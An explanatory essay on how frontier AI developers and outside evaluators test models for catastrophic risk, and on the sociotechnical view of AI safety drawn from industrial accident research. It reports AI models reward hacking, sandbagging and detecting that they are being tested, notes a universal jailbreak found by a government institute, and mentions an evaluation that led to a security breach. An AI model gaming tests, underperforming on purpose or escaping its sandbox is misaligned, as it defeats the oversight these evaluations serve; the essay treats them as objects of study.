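# Should AI Developers Evaluate the Risks of Their Own Models? Self-Evaluation, Outside Evaluation and the Sociotechnical View of Safety

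## How are the risks of frontier models evaluated, and by whom?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and the companies that train them are called frontier developers. The leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Before a developer releases a new model, its staff run capability-risk evaluations, which test whether the model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. In most cases, the developer runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. Outside research groups and government institutes also test models, usually with the developer's permission.

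The dispute over whether developers should do this much of the work themselves is hard to follow without knowing what an evaluation consists of. Each of the three companies has published a safety framework, a policy that states which dangers it tests for, what level of ability it considers worrying, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. The frameworks differ more in vocabulary than in structure.

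### One evaluation from start to finish

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every step, with biological weapons as a worked example. The text may soon change. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI had begun rewriting it after a model named Astra came near the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The order of the steps will probably stay, because Google and Anthropic follow much the same one.

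Evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and how. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria: the harm has a plausible causal path, the ability in question can be measured, the harm would be severe (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), it was out of reach with older tools, and it would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company uses the threat model to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it has said it will act. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete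 the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI has said it will not release a High model without adequate safeguards, and will halt further development of a Critical one until it has determined what safeguards would be adequate.

Nobody can safely test for this directly, so evaluators build stand-in tasks. Specialists in the field wrote OpenAI's, which cover five stages of making a biological weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release). Some test whether the model can explain how to fix a laboratory process that has gone wrong. Others test whether it can use tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a wider range of methods. The institute's staff use question sets graded by a language model, which follows experts' marking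 schemes and has been calibrated on human experts' scores. They set hacking exercises in which the model has to find a "flag", a piece of text hidden in a target computer. They also give experts open-ended sessions with the model, and run uplift studies, which compare people using the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. An uplift study comes closest to the threat model, but it is slow and expensive, and the institute does not think it practical for every danger.

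The next step, elicitation, means getting a model to show its full ability. A model may refuse a dangerous request that it could fulfil, or fail at a task that it could do with better instructions. OpenAI therefore tests with its most powerful settings, on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and with the best available scaffolding, software around the model that gives it tools and lets it work in several steps. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, testers should also try training the model further, because anyone who downloads the weights could do the same.

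*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case that shows how much this matters. On one test of hacking skill, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type. Other researchers then gave the same model new scaffolding, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. Testing can therefore prove that a model has an ability, but a low score proves only that the testers did not find it. OpenAI accepts this and regards any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that no amount of testing with current methods can establish an upper bound. Conversely, testers will overstate a model's ability if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so the AI Security Institute keeps the tasks used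 for tuning separate from those used for scoring.

Developers' tests do not always draw out a model's full capabilities. Anthropic acknowledged in its log of policy changes in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for doing this, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated capabilities.

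Staff then compare the scores with the threshold. For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance an "indicative" score that would suggest the model may have crossed the threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The committee considers how sound the tests were as well as the scores. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert testing, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" meant to give early warning that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Like OpenAI, the AI Security Institute escalates from automated tests, which take a few days, to expert testing and uplift studies, which can take several weeks.

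If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI assesses the safeguards. It lists the ways the harm could occur, matches each with a safeguard, and sets a measure of how well that safeguard has to work. The company might argue that users cannot get round the model's refusals, that monitoring would catch a malicious user in time, or that only trusted customers have access. It presents the evidence in a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk.

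The Safety Advisory Group judges whether that remaining risk is low enough and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group's judgement also takes other companies into account. If a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI allows itself to relax its own, provided that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, that it admits the change publicly and that it stays more protective than the rival. Google also considers what other public models can already do.

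This sequence originally centered on public release, but developers have begun to apply parts of it earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two months later, describes separate protections for research, use by its own staff and release to the public.

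### Running the test, reading it and accepting the risk

People arguing about who should "evaluate" a model tend to merge three jobs: running the test, interpreting the result, and deciding what risk is acceptable. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a set of questions about faulty laboratory procedures. Any competent team with the same access should be able to reproduce that number. But two biologists might disagree about whether a novice could make a weapon with this model, because that has to be inferred. Deciding whether faster medical research justifies a slightly higher chance of an attack is a value judgement, and skill at testing gives nobody special authority to make it.

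Outsiders are more involved in running tests than in any other part of risk evaluation. Developers still run most of the tests, but research groups and government institutes run their own on many major models.

Developers largely interpret their own evaluation results. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group does this and can choose whether to ask for an independent expert opinion. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own specialists draft a risk report every three to six months that sets out the evidence, argues for a particular level of risk and explains why the benefits justify it. Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Outsiders have started to comment on these interpretations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit research group, now publishes reviews of developers' risk assessments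 as well as its own tests.

Company executives decide whether a risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management. The board and the trust have to approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already impose. Anthropic writes in the same policy, though, that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and determine whose safety arguments are adequate. The three companies' own frameworks do not give any outside evaluator that power.

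### Kinds of evaluator

In self-evaluation, or first-party evaluation, developers evaluate their own models. A recent example is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers threat modelling, a comparison with Google's capability levels, external testing, and a check for evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell that it is being tested) and deliberate underperformance. Google wrote the whole report, including the part on external testing.

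In a contracted, or second-party, evaluation, the developer hires an outside body and sets its terms. OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss, a model released with downloadable weights, was close to this. The company had trained the model adversarially to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Because that was expensive, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. Over several weeks it sent them records of the tests and collected their recommendations. The assessors could criticise the experiment, but OpenAI had already chosen the question it would address. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has since published more general preferences, with four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before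 they publish.

A third-party evaluation comes from a body that the developer neither controls nor pays for its findings. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. An evaluator that takes no payment can still need the developer's permission. METR lists fifteen model evaluation reports, twelve of which were done in partnership with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

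Government institutes are also third parties. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models before and after release, and it can draw on national security information that private groups lack. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Before the name change, the American institute signed a memorandum of understanding with the British one, and the two began joint testing. After its first year, the British institute thought the science was too young for outside tests to certify with confidence that a system is safe, but it considered them useful for checking companies' claims and finding weaknesses that developers had missed.

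An audit uses non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against a standard. Anthropic has committed to commissioning an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the main procedures in its own policy. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor could confirm that every risk report came out on time without judging whether the risk was low.

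Regulation means that a public authority sets the requirements and can enforce them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to retain an independent auditor every year. The categories overlap here because the state requires the audit but the developer hires the auditor.

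Companies often describe outside involvement as red-teaming, which is usually less extensive than an evaluation. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks developers' safety practices, gave rough numbers for the difference. In external red-teaming, several subject experts each spend around ten hours trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. In an external evaluation, a team skilled at elicitation runs a standard set of tests that it may have spent 10,000 hours developing.

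### What developers promise outsiders

All three frameworks provide for outside evaluators, but with conditions. Anthropic's risk reports will cover evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible", and only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing. Google will review "external evaluations", also "as appropriate". Each developer judges whether its own conditions are met, so it would be hard for anyone else to show that it had broken its promise.

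Anthropic has made one firmer commitment, which is to obtain a full external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for an outside reader to assess the conclusions. The company itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

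### From GPT-4 to late 2026

The outside tests on METR's list begin in March 2023, when the group, then named ARC Evals, reported on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The next entry is from August 2024. This gap fits AI Lab Watch's complaint in 2024 that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. AI Lab Watch could find only one recent case of a developer giving an evaluator access before release. In that case, Google DeepMind shared models with the British institute, but kept their safety training in place and did not let the institute train them further.

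Reports then became fairly regular, up to one on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Evaluators' access stayed narrow for most of that time. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside tests until recently usually took place shortly before release, on the finished model. Charnock and colleagues report that most evaluators worked through an API, which let them send requests to a model remotely but not see the systems around it. During 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI let evaluators into their offices for short periods. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. On November 16, the company announced on-site work by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,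 Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

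## What does it mean to call AI safety sociotechnical?

Most evaluations of frontier models examine little beyond the model itself. Many researchers think this leaves out much of what makes an AI system safe or dangerous. They call AI safety "sociotechnical", meaning that it depends on the technology together with the people and organisations that build, sell and use it. The word comes from a study of coal mining, but most of the ideas it now stands for in AI came later, from people who investigated industrial accidents.

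### Coal mines and nuclear reactors

In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a research body in London, was studying how British industry could produce more without much new capital spending. The newly nationalised coal mines kept adding machinery, but output did not keep pace, and on average a fifth of the miners were absent. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalls that a colleague, a former miner, returned to his old pit in South Yorkshire and found men working a new seam in an unusual way.

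Under the mechanised method used elsewhere in the pit, each man did a single task and supervisors coordinated the work. On the new seam, small groups swapped roles and shifts among themselves and needed little supervision. Productivity was high, and accidents and absences were infrequent. The miners had revived a way of working from before mechanisation and adapted it to newer equipment. Trist concluded that machinery does not determine how people must organise around it, and that results depend on how well the machinery and the organisation fit together. He proposed treating a workplace as one "socio-technical system". Better roof control had also changed how the men could cut the new seam, so the comparison was not a clean experiment. Trist, Higgin and colleagues later developed the idea in the pits of north-west Durham, while a parallel project applied it in the Indian textile industry.

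The Tavistock researchers mainly wanted to explain output and morale. Accidents became a major concern after 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow traces the meltdown to four failures. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

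The sociologist Perrow argues that accidents like this are inevitable in systems whose parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw (interactive complexity) and in which trouble spreads before anyone can contain it (tight coupling). A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand its failures even when they cannot stop them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone else can take an absent teacher's class.

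In Perrow's account, something still breaks, even if it is small. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that accidents also happen when every part works as intended. "Safety is a system property, not a component property," she writes in a passage quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014). *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI. A healthcare model in the United States chose patients for extra care by using their healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients there spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and predicting costs more accurately would not have helped.

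Perrow and Leveson also disagree about the remedy. Perrow thinks that society should abandon, shrink or completely redesign the most dangerous systems, and warns that extra safety devices can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept this criticism of redundancy but reply that redundancy is among the least effective ways to make a system safe. Designers can often remove a hazard, or separate parts so that trouble does not spread. In system safety, Leveson's discipline, engineers look for such changes across the whole system, including its management.

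### What NASA knew before Challenger

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated at a televised hearing how a rubber seal called an O-ring would fail in the cold. A part did fail, so Challenger does not illustrate Leveson's claim about accidents in which nothing breaks. Perrow does not count it as a system accident either, because he thinks designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes.

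The Challenger disaster matters to the sociotechnical view because some people knew about the danger. As Kroll and colleagues recount, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching below the temperature range the rockets were designed for made failure more likely, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the launch decision, called the process behind it the "normalization of deviance". An organisation tolerates a departure from its standards, nothing visibly bad follows, and people come to regard the departure as normal.

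NASA had many opportunities to form this habit. According to Dulac and colleagues, more than 3,000 waivers were in force on the shuttle at any time, each allowing it to fly with a potential problem unresolved. The shuttle had a little over 4,000 components whose failure could lead to its loss, though some had a backup. NASA also needed frequent flights to justify its budget, and a faster schedule left less time for maintenance and testing.

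NASA's problem was less with testing than with how it interpreted the evidence and decided what risk to accept. The engineers already had a case against launching, and another laboratory test of the O-ring might have strengthened it, but they lacked the standing to stop the launch. An AI company could make the same mistake even if its evaluations were excellent.

### Three layers of evaluation

The word "sociotechnical" spread through AI policy in 2023. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), a letter in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson complained that companies were investing in technical safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit AI's "current and potential" dangers. That November, Lazar helped organise a workshop at Stanford that brought technical safety researchers together with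 people who study fairness and accountability. In *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), Valenzuela and Harding report that much of the discussion was about who gets a say in AI safety.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), a paper from the frontier developer Google DeepMind, proposes dividing evaluation into three layers, each of which covers more of the context in which a system is used than the last. Its main example is misinformation. Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that sometimes invents facts.

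The capability layer concerns the chatbot itself. Evaluators measure how often its answers are false and check whether it does worse in some languages or on some subjects. They can also inspect the training data and the filters that block certain outputs. From this they can judge how much false material the chatbot is likely to produce, but not whether it will mislead anyone.

The human interaction layer concerns people using the chatbot. Evaluators might test whether users believe its false answers, whether a warning label helps, and whether people come to rely on it too much over several weeks. The same error rate can matter more in a news service than in a tool for writing fiction, because readers expect news to be true. This layer also covers deliberate misuse, so evaluators might measure how hard it is to make the chatbot produce propaganda.

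The systemic impact layer concerns the society around the chatbot. If millions of people use it, public trust in news may fall even though the effect on any one user is too small to detect. The outcome will depend partly on whether the country has fact-checkers and news sources that people trust. Evaluators can study a limited release, use comparable technologies to forecast the effects, or track the effects after launch.

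Evaluators do not have to work through the layers in order. A forecast of economic effects can begin before a model exists, and a capability test can continue after release. The boundaries between layers are also not sharp. If a tester gets a forbidden answer by attacking the chatbot, the answer is evidence about capability, and the effort it took is evidence about human interaction.

Google DeepMind (2023) reported that 85.6% of the evaluations its researchers could find tested capability, 9.1% tested human interaction and 5.3% tested systemic impact. The team later reviewed more than 200 evaluations from the literature up to December 2023, and *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reported that most of them again looked at a model's outputs in isolation. These figures are now three years old, and they count published evaluations regardless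 of size, so an automated question set counts as much as a long study of users. The framework of capability, human interaction and systemic impact is still in use, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about how people label data for language models, sets out the same three layers.

### Scores and organisations

All three layers cover the AI system and its effects on users and society. Kroll and colleagues also examine the organisation that made the system. The title of their paper, published in July 2026, alludes to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book attacking American carmakers for blaming crashes on drivers and roads while ignoring the design of their cars. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model separates two categories, such as harmful and harmless text.

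The paper treats all such scores as measurements of a component. A model may do well on benchmarks for bias, alignment or resistance to attack, and Kroll and colleagues agree that responsible design requires this. But the score describes only how the model behaved under test conditions, not the customer who connects it to a hospital's records, the nurse who has to catch its mistakes, or the manager who decides to release it despite a bad result. The paper draws on past disasters to list six organisational hazards, which are conditions that can lead to an accident but have not yet caused one.

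| Hazard | What goes wrong | How it appears in AI, according to Kroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | People underestimate danger, or each knows only a part of it | Companies treat good benchmark scores as safety |
| Incentives | Growth and deadlines outweigh caution | Staff earn rewards for releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush | Staff save time by cutting safety work | Companies speak of a race and release unfinished products |
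| No bad news | Staff hide problems or managers ignore them | Legal and publicity teams control findings about harm |
| Safe parts, unsafe system | Parts that work correctly combine badly | Companies rely on filters and on certifying the model |
| Passing on responsibility | Operators and users take the blame | A "human in the loop" is liable for errors they could not prevent |

Some of this matches what developers have published. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot veto decisions by the company's leadership. But the evidence about AI companies is thinner than the evidence about disasters. Much of it consists of short examples, such as former Facebook employee Frances Haugen's testimony that the company ignored its own research on Instagram and teenage girls' mental health.

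Learning from disasters alone also has a problem, which Perrow himself points out. Investigators blame the conditions they find at the site of an accident, but nobody investigates the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Many companies are rushed and dislike bad news, and few cause catastrophes. Assessors can therefore reasonably use the list to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how likely an accident is.

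Kroll and colleagues are almost as critical of checks on models as they are of developers. They class "model-focused auditing and documentation practices" among "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", because people carry them out without showing that they make anything safer. This criticism applies to some outside evaluation too. An independent group that sends questions to a model over the internet is still measuring a component, and its report changes nothing if executives are free to ignore it. The paper also warns that internal critics may give only "the appearance of scrutiny" if they lack independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions.

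These audits may still work even though they are unvalidated, and Kroll and colleagues want researchers to find out whether they do. They favour Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which analysts map who or what controls each part of a system and search the map for routes to an accident. They acknowledge that STAMP's value for AI is also uncertain, since nobody yet knows how well it will transfer, and that a company could mistake a completed analysis for a safe system. They add that any reduction in risk is hard to measure because an absence of accidents does not show that the danger has gone.

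Their best example of an organisational remedy is site reliability engineering, a practice at large internet companies in which managers agree in advance how much a service may fail. If the service exceeds this "error budget", the engineers can delay new features. Managers can usually overrule them, but the practice is designed to discourage this and requires a written review afterwards.

Capability thresholds resemble error budgets, since both commit a company to act before it knows how inconvenient that will be. But a company loses money when its own website goes down, while much of the damage from a misused model would fall on other people. Kroll and colleagues accept this limit, and think regulation or some other outside force has to put pressure on companies where safety conflicts with their own interests.

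### Context, organisation and participation

People who call AI safety sociotechnical may be making any of three claims, and someone can accept one without the others.

The claim about context is that nobody can tell how safe a model is without knowing who uses it, for what and in what surroundings. Weidinger and colleagues based their layers of evaluation on this claim. It is empirical and the easiest of the three to defend, because researchers can test the same model in different settings and compare the results.

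The organisational claim is that the developer is part of the hazard. It rests on cases like the Challenger disaster, and it implies that an assessor should examine how a company makes decisions as well as what its model can do. Someone could accept this claim and still believe that the main dangers lie in the model, since a badly run company would handle a dangerous model badly.

The claim about participation is that the people whom AI may harm should help decide what counts as harm. This is partly a moral claim. Weidinger and colleagues argue that every evaluation contains value judgements, starting with the choice of what to measure. They also argue that thresholds for "safe enough" need a legitimate source, such as democratic institutions or deliberation that includes those affected. Dulac and colleagues, who approach the question from engineering, similarly write that specialists can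 estimate a risk, but that how much risk to accept is also a moral and political question.

At Stanford, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell offered a mathematical argument for participation, based on work with Simon Zhuang. If someone cares about ten things but gives a powerful optimiser a goal that mentions only nine, then under mild assumptions the optimiser will keep sacrificing the tenth to improve the others, until the person is worse off than at the start by an arbitrarily large amount. If each of the ten things matters to a different person, anyone the designers leave out will be harmed, as well as missing the benefits. Members of the audience pointed out that the proof treats the ten things as independent, and that the conclusion may not follow if they are linked.

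Even where the proof holds, it shows only that designers must take everyone's interests into account, which a well-informed expert might do on other people's behalf. The practical objection to relying on experts is that they overlook things. Kroll and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a fingertip. Most are far less accurate on darker skin. Earlier studies had judged the error acceptable, and the US Food and Drug Administration issued a formal alert only in 2021, after work done largely by Black engineers.

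Developers have tried participation on a small scale. Google DeepMind researchers held focus groups with women and members of three ethnic minorities in the United States to draw up rules for a language model. The resulting rules differed in important ways from those developers had written. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles. A model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on the company's and showed slightly less bias. Valenzuela and Harding report that the workshop audience doubted whether a leading developer's focus groups could make its rules legitimate, because its researchers still wrote the final version.

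### Is the idea too vague?

Supporters of the sociotechnical view acknowledge that people use the word "sociotechnical" loosely. Chen and Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* found that government documents sometimes leave it undefined, or define it as little more than the interaction of technology and society. AI companies apply it to very different kinds of work. Some engineers use it for social problems they would rather leave to someone else, which is nearly the opposite of what Trist meant.

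Chen and Metcalf reply that the term names a method, in which the analyst treats a technology and its surroundings as one unit to explain what happens when people use it. This is a fair answer when the analyst says which surroundings matter and how, rather than just using the word to signal that a problem is complicated. The Tavistock researchers did this when they linked the mines' poor results to the division of labour underground.

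System safety offers a stricter procedure. Shalaleh Rismani, a researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal, explained to the Stanford workshop how to apply STPA (System Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis that goes with Leveson's model. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then map who controls what, identify control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each might lead to a loss. Rismani also described its limits. The method depends on people knowing which losses they care about and having some control over the system, so it may not work well for chatbots, which can receive and produce almost anything. A security framework is usually more suitable for deliberate attacks.

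### Can evaluators measure weapons risk in the model alone?

Another objection to the sociotechnical view concerns deliberate attacks. The harm from a false news story depends on its readers, but a correct recipe for a pathogen is dangerous in almost any setting, because one malicious reader is enough. Once a company has published a model's weights, it also can't control the setting. According to this objection, evaluators can measure weapons risk largely by testing the model itself, and studying its social surroundings mostly adds delay.

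However, the developers' own definitions cover more than the model. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021. Uplift studies test this directly, and Weidinger and colleagues would place them in the human interaction layer, which includes how easily people can use a model maliciously.

The objection still has some force. A model that cannot solve laboratory problems will not help anyone solve them, so a trustworthy low score would settle the question without a study of users. But Barnett and Thiergart argued that current tests cannot provide such a score. The user's skill also matters little if a model could do all the work itself, which is one of the cases that OpenAI's "Critical" threshold covers. Evaluators can therefore learn more from capability tests about weapons than about misinformation. The claim about organisation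 still applies to both, because company staff decide who gets access, watch for misuse and protect the model's weights from theft.

### Present harms and future catastrophes

Sociotechnical authors disagree about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes this as a danger that people attribute to the machine itself, regardless of how anyone uses it. Kroll and colleagues reject that framing. They argue that risk arises when components interact in a specific, real system, and that speculation about future inventions draws attention away from present harm, much of it to people who are already marginalised. They also object to the assumption that AI is so new that safety has to start from scratch.

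This rejection fits poorly with some of their own advice. They list limited imagination about what could go wrong as one cause of poor risk perception, and they recommend the premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. They could answer that a premortem starts from an actual project, and that nobody can map the controls around a machine that does not exist. That is a good reply to speculation about the distant future, but it is less persuasive about the models that frontier developers are testing today, which have known owners, staff, customers and safeguards. An analyst could apply system safety to a catastrophic failure of one of these models as readily as to a biased hospital algorithm.

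People worried about existential risk can also point to a real difference between AI and older technology. A model that can tell it is being tested might behave differently during the test, which an O-ring does not do. Experience with valves and seals therefore offers little guidance on such a model. But this difference is also a reason to trust model scores less, which Kroll and colleagues recommend on other grounds.

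Other authors want to combine the two agendas. Weidinger and colleagues think their layers can accommodate both, since the risks that concern each group increasingly come from the same systems over similar periods. In their *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), who include the alignment researchers Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, acknowledge past conflict but find "significant overlap" in the outcomes the two groups want. The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes the same point to technical colleagues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024). He writes that they would like to find a field so certain to help humanity that they need not worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics, but that no such field exists, even in technical alignment work.

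## What is the case for letting developers evaluate their own models?

Developers know their models better than anyone else, and they can act on a bad result the same day. Most arguments for self-evaluation start from one of these facts, but people draw two different conclusions from them. The weak thesis is that self-evaluation is necessary, because no arrangement would work if developers stopped testing their own models. The strong thesis is that self-evaluation is enough, so outsiders don't need to check it.

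Few people dispute the weak thesis, but the strong one is hard to find in print, even from the companies it would benefit. Anthropic's policy favours having third parties judge developers' safety arguments. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asks Congress to require independent assessment. Lehane adds that the recent jump in capabilities led OpenAI to support some state bills it had earlier declined to endorse. The strong thesis still matters in practice because a developer that skips an outside check when no law requires one is acting as though the thesis were true.

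The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, takes a position somewhere between the two. Its 2025 report on third-party assessments says that they "can complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes", and describes three possible uses for them. First, assessors can confirm the developer's own work. For example, if a company reports that a model fell just short of a threshold for autonomous AI research, an assessor might rerun those tests or examine whether they measure the right thing. Second, assessors can add robustness by applying their own methods or by attacking the safeguards as a criminal would. Third, they can supplement a company's staff. A biosecurity specialist might, for instance, help design tests for internal use.

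The forum recommends all of this "where appropriate" and lets developers choose when to involve outsiders and how deeply. Its report describes what member companies do and sets no standard, so a developer could agree with all of it and never commission an outside test. The forum also lets a company's own employees do some of the open-ended testing that it lists under third-party assessment, provided they are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original work.

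### Access and elicitation

The most persuasive argument for self-evaluation is that a score depends heavily on how the tester sets up the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that setup matters more now than it did when evaluators asked a chatbot a question and graded the answer. Current models work through long tasks with tools, and the scaffolding around them (OpenAI calls it a "harness") affects whether they finish. In OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 did better when the scaffolding condensed earlier work so that the important parts stayed available as the task grew longer, and a tester who left this feature out would have underestimated the model.

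Test results also depend on how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) the model is allowed to use. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit in one set of hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit the institute tried, so even that score was a lower bound.

A developer can test its model with large amounts of computing power, engineers who built the scaffolding alongside the model, and versions of the model that rarely refuse requests. It is also well placed to notice misleading scores. OpenAI lists five common causes of such scores, and a tester needs different material to detect each one.

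| Cause | Usual effect on the score | What helps a tester detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: the model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring | Too high | Step-by-step records, with a person to read them |
| Refusals: the model declines a task it could do | Too low | The same records, or a version that does not refuse |
| Contamination: the answers were in the training data or are available online | Too high | The training data, or newly written tasks |
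| Broken tasks: the answer key is wrong or files are missing | Usually too low | The task files |
| Sandbagging: the model underperforms on purpose | Too low | The model's written reasoning |

Someone who can only send requests to a finished model has no access to the training data and may see little of the model's reasoning. This gives the developer an advantage, but it can share its access and knowledge with outside evaluators. OpenAI gives them advice on elicitation, and has let METR and Apollo Research read its models' reasoning since GPT-5.

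Outsiders with good access have found things that raw scores alone would not have shown. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, but this fell to about six after reviewers excluded successes that came from reward hacking. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring, but its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with 0% of the comparison samples.

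The AI Security Institute used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to build scaffolding for an attack on GPT-5.5. Its testers found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that got the model to produce forbidden hacking material across the malicious requests OpenAI supplied.

Insiders also do not always use their advantage, as Anthropic's admission about its own elicitation showed, and outside researchers drew out GPT-4 Turbo's hacking ability. The argument from access therefore supports the weak thesis well, but it fails to support the strong one because it is an equally good argument for giving outsiders more access.

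### Testing early and fixing what turns up

Developers can test a model throughout the period in which it could cause harm. An outside evaluator who receives it a few weeks before release has missed much of that period. A model with access to tools can do damage while it is still in training or while only the company's staff are using it, and thieves can steal its weights at any time.

OpenAI's work on its Astra models is an example. In the summer of 2026, one of the company's model evaluations led to a security breach at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It then resumed smaller work under stricter controls but held back some larger runs for longer, restarting a large one on August 28. The company also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, according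 to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. Only someone working alongside the training team could run such a check in time.

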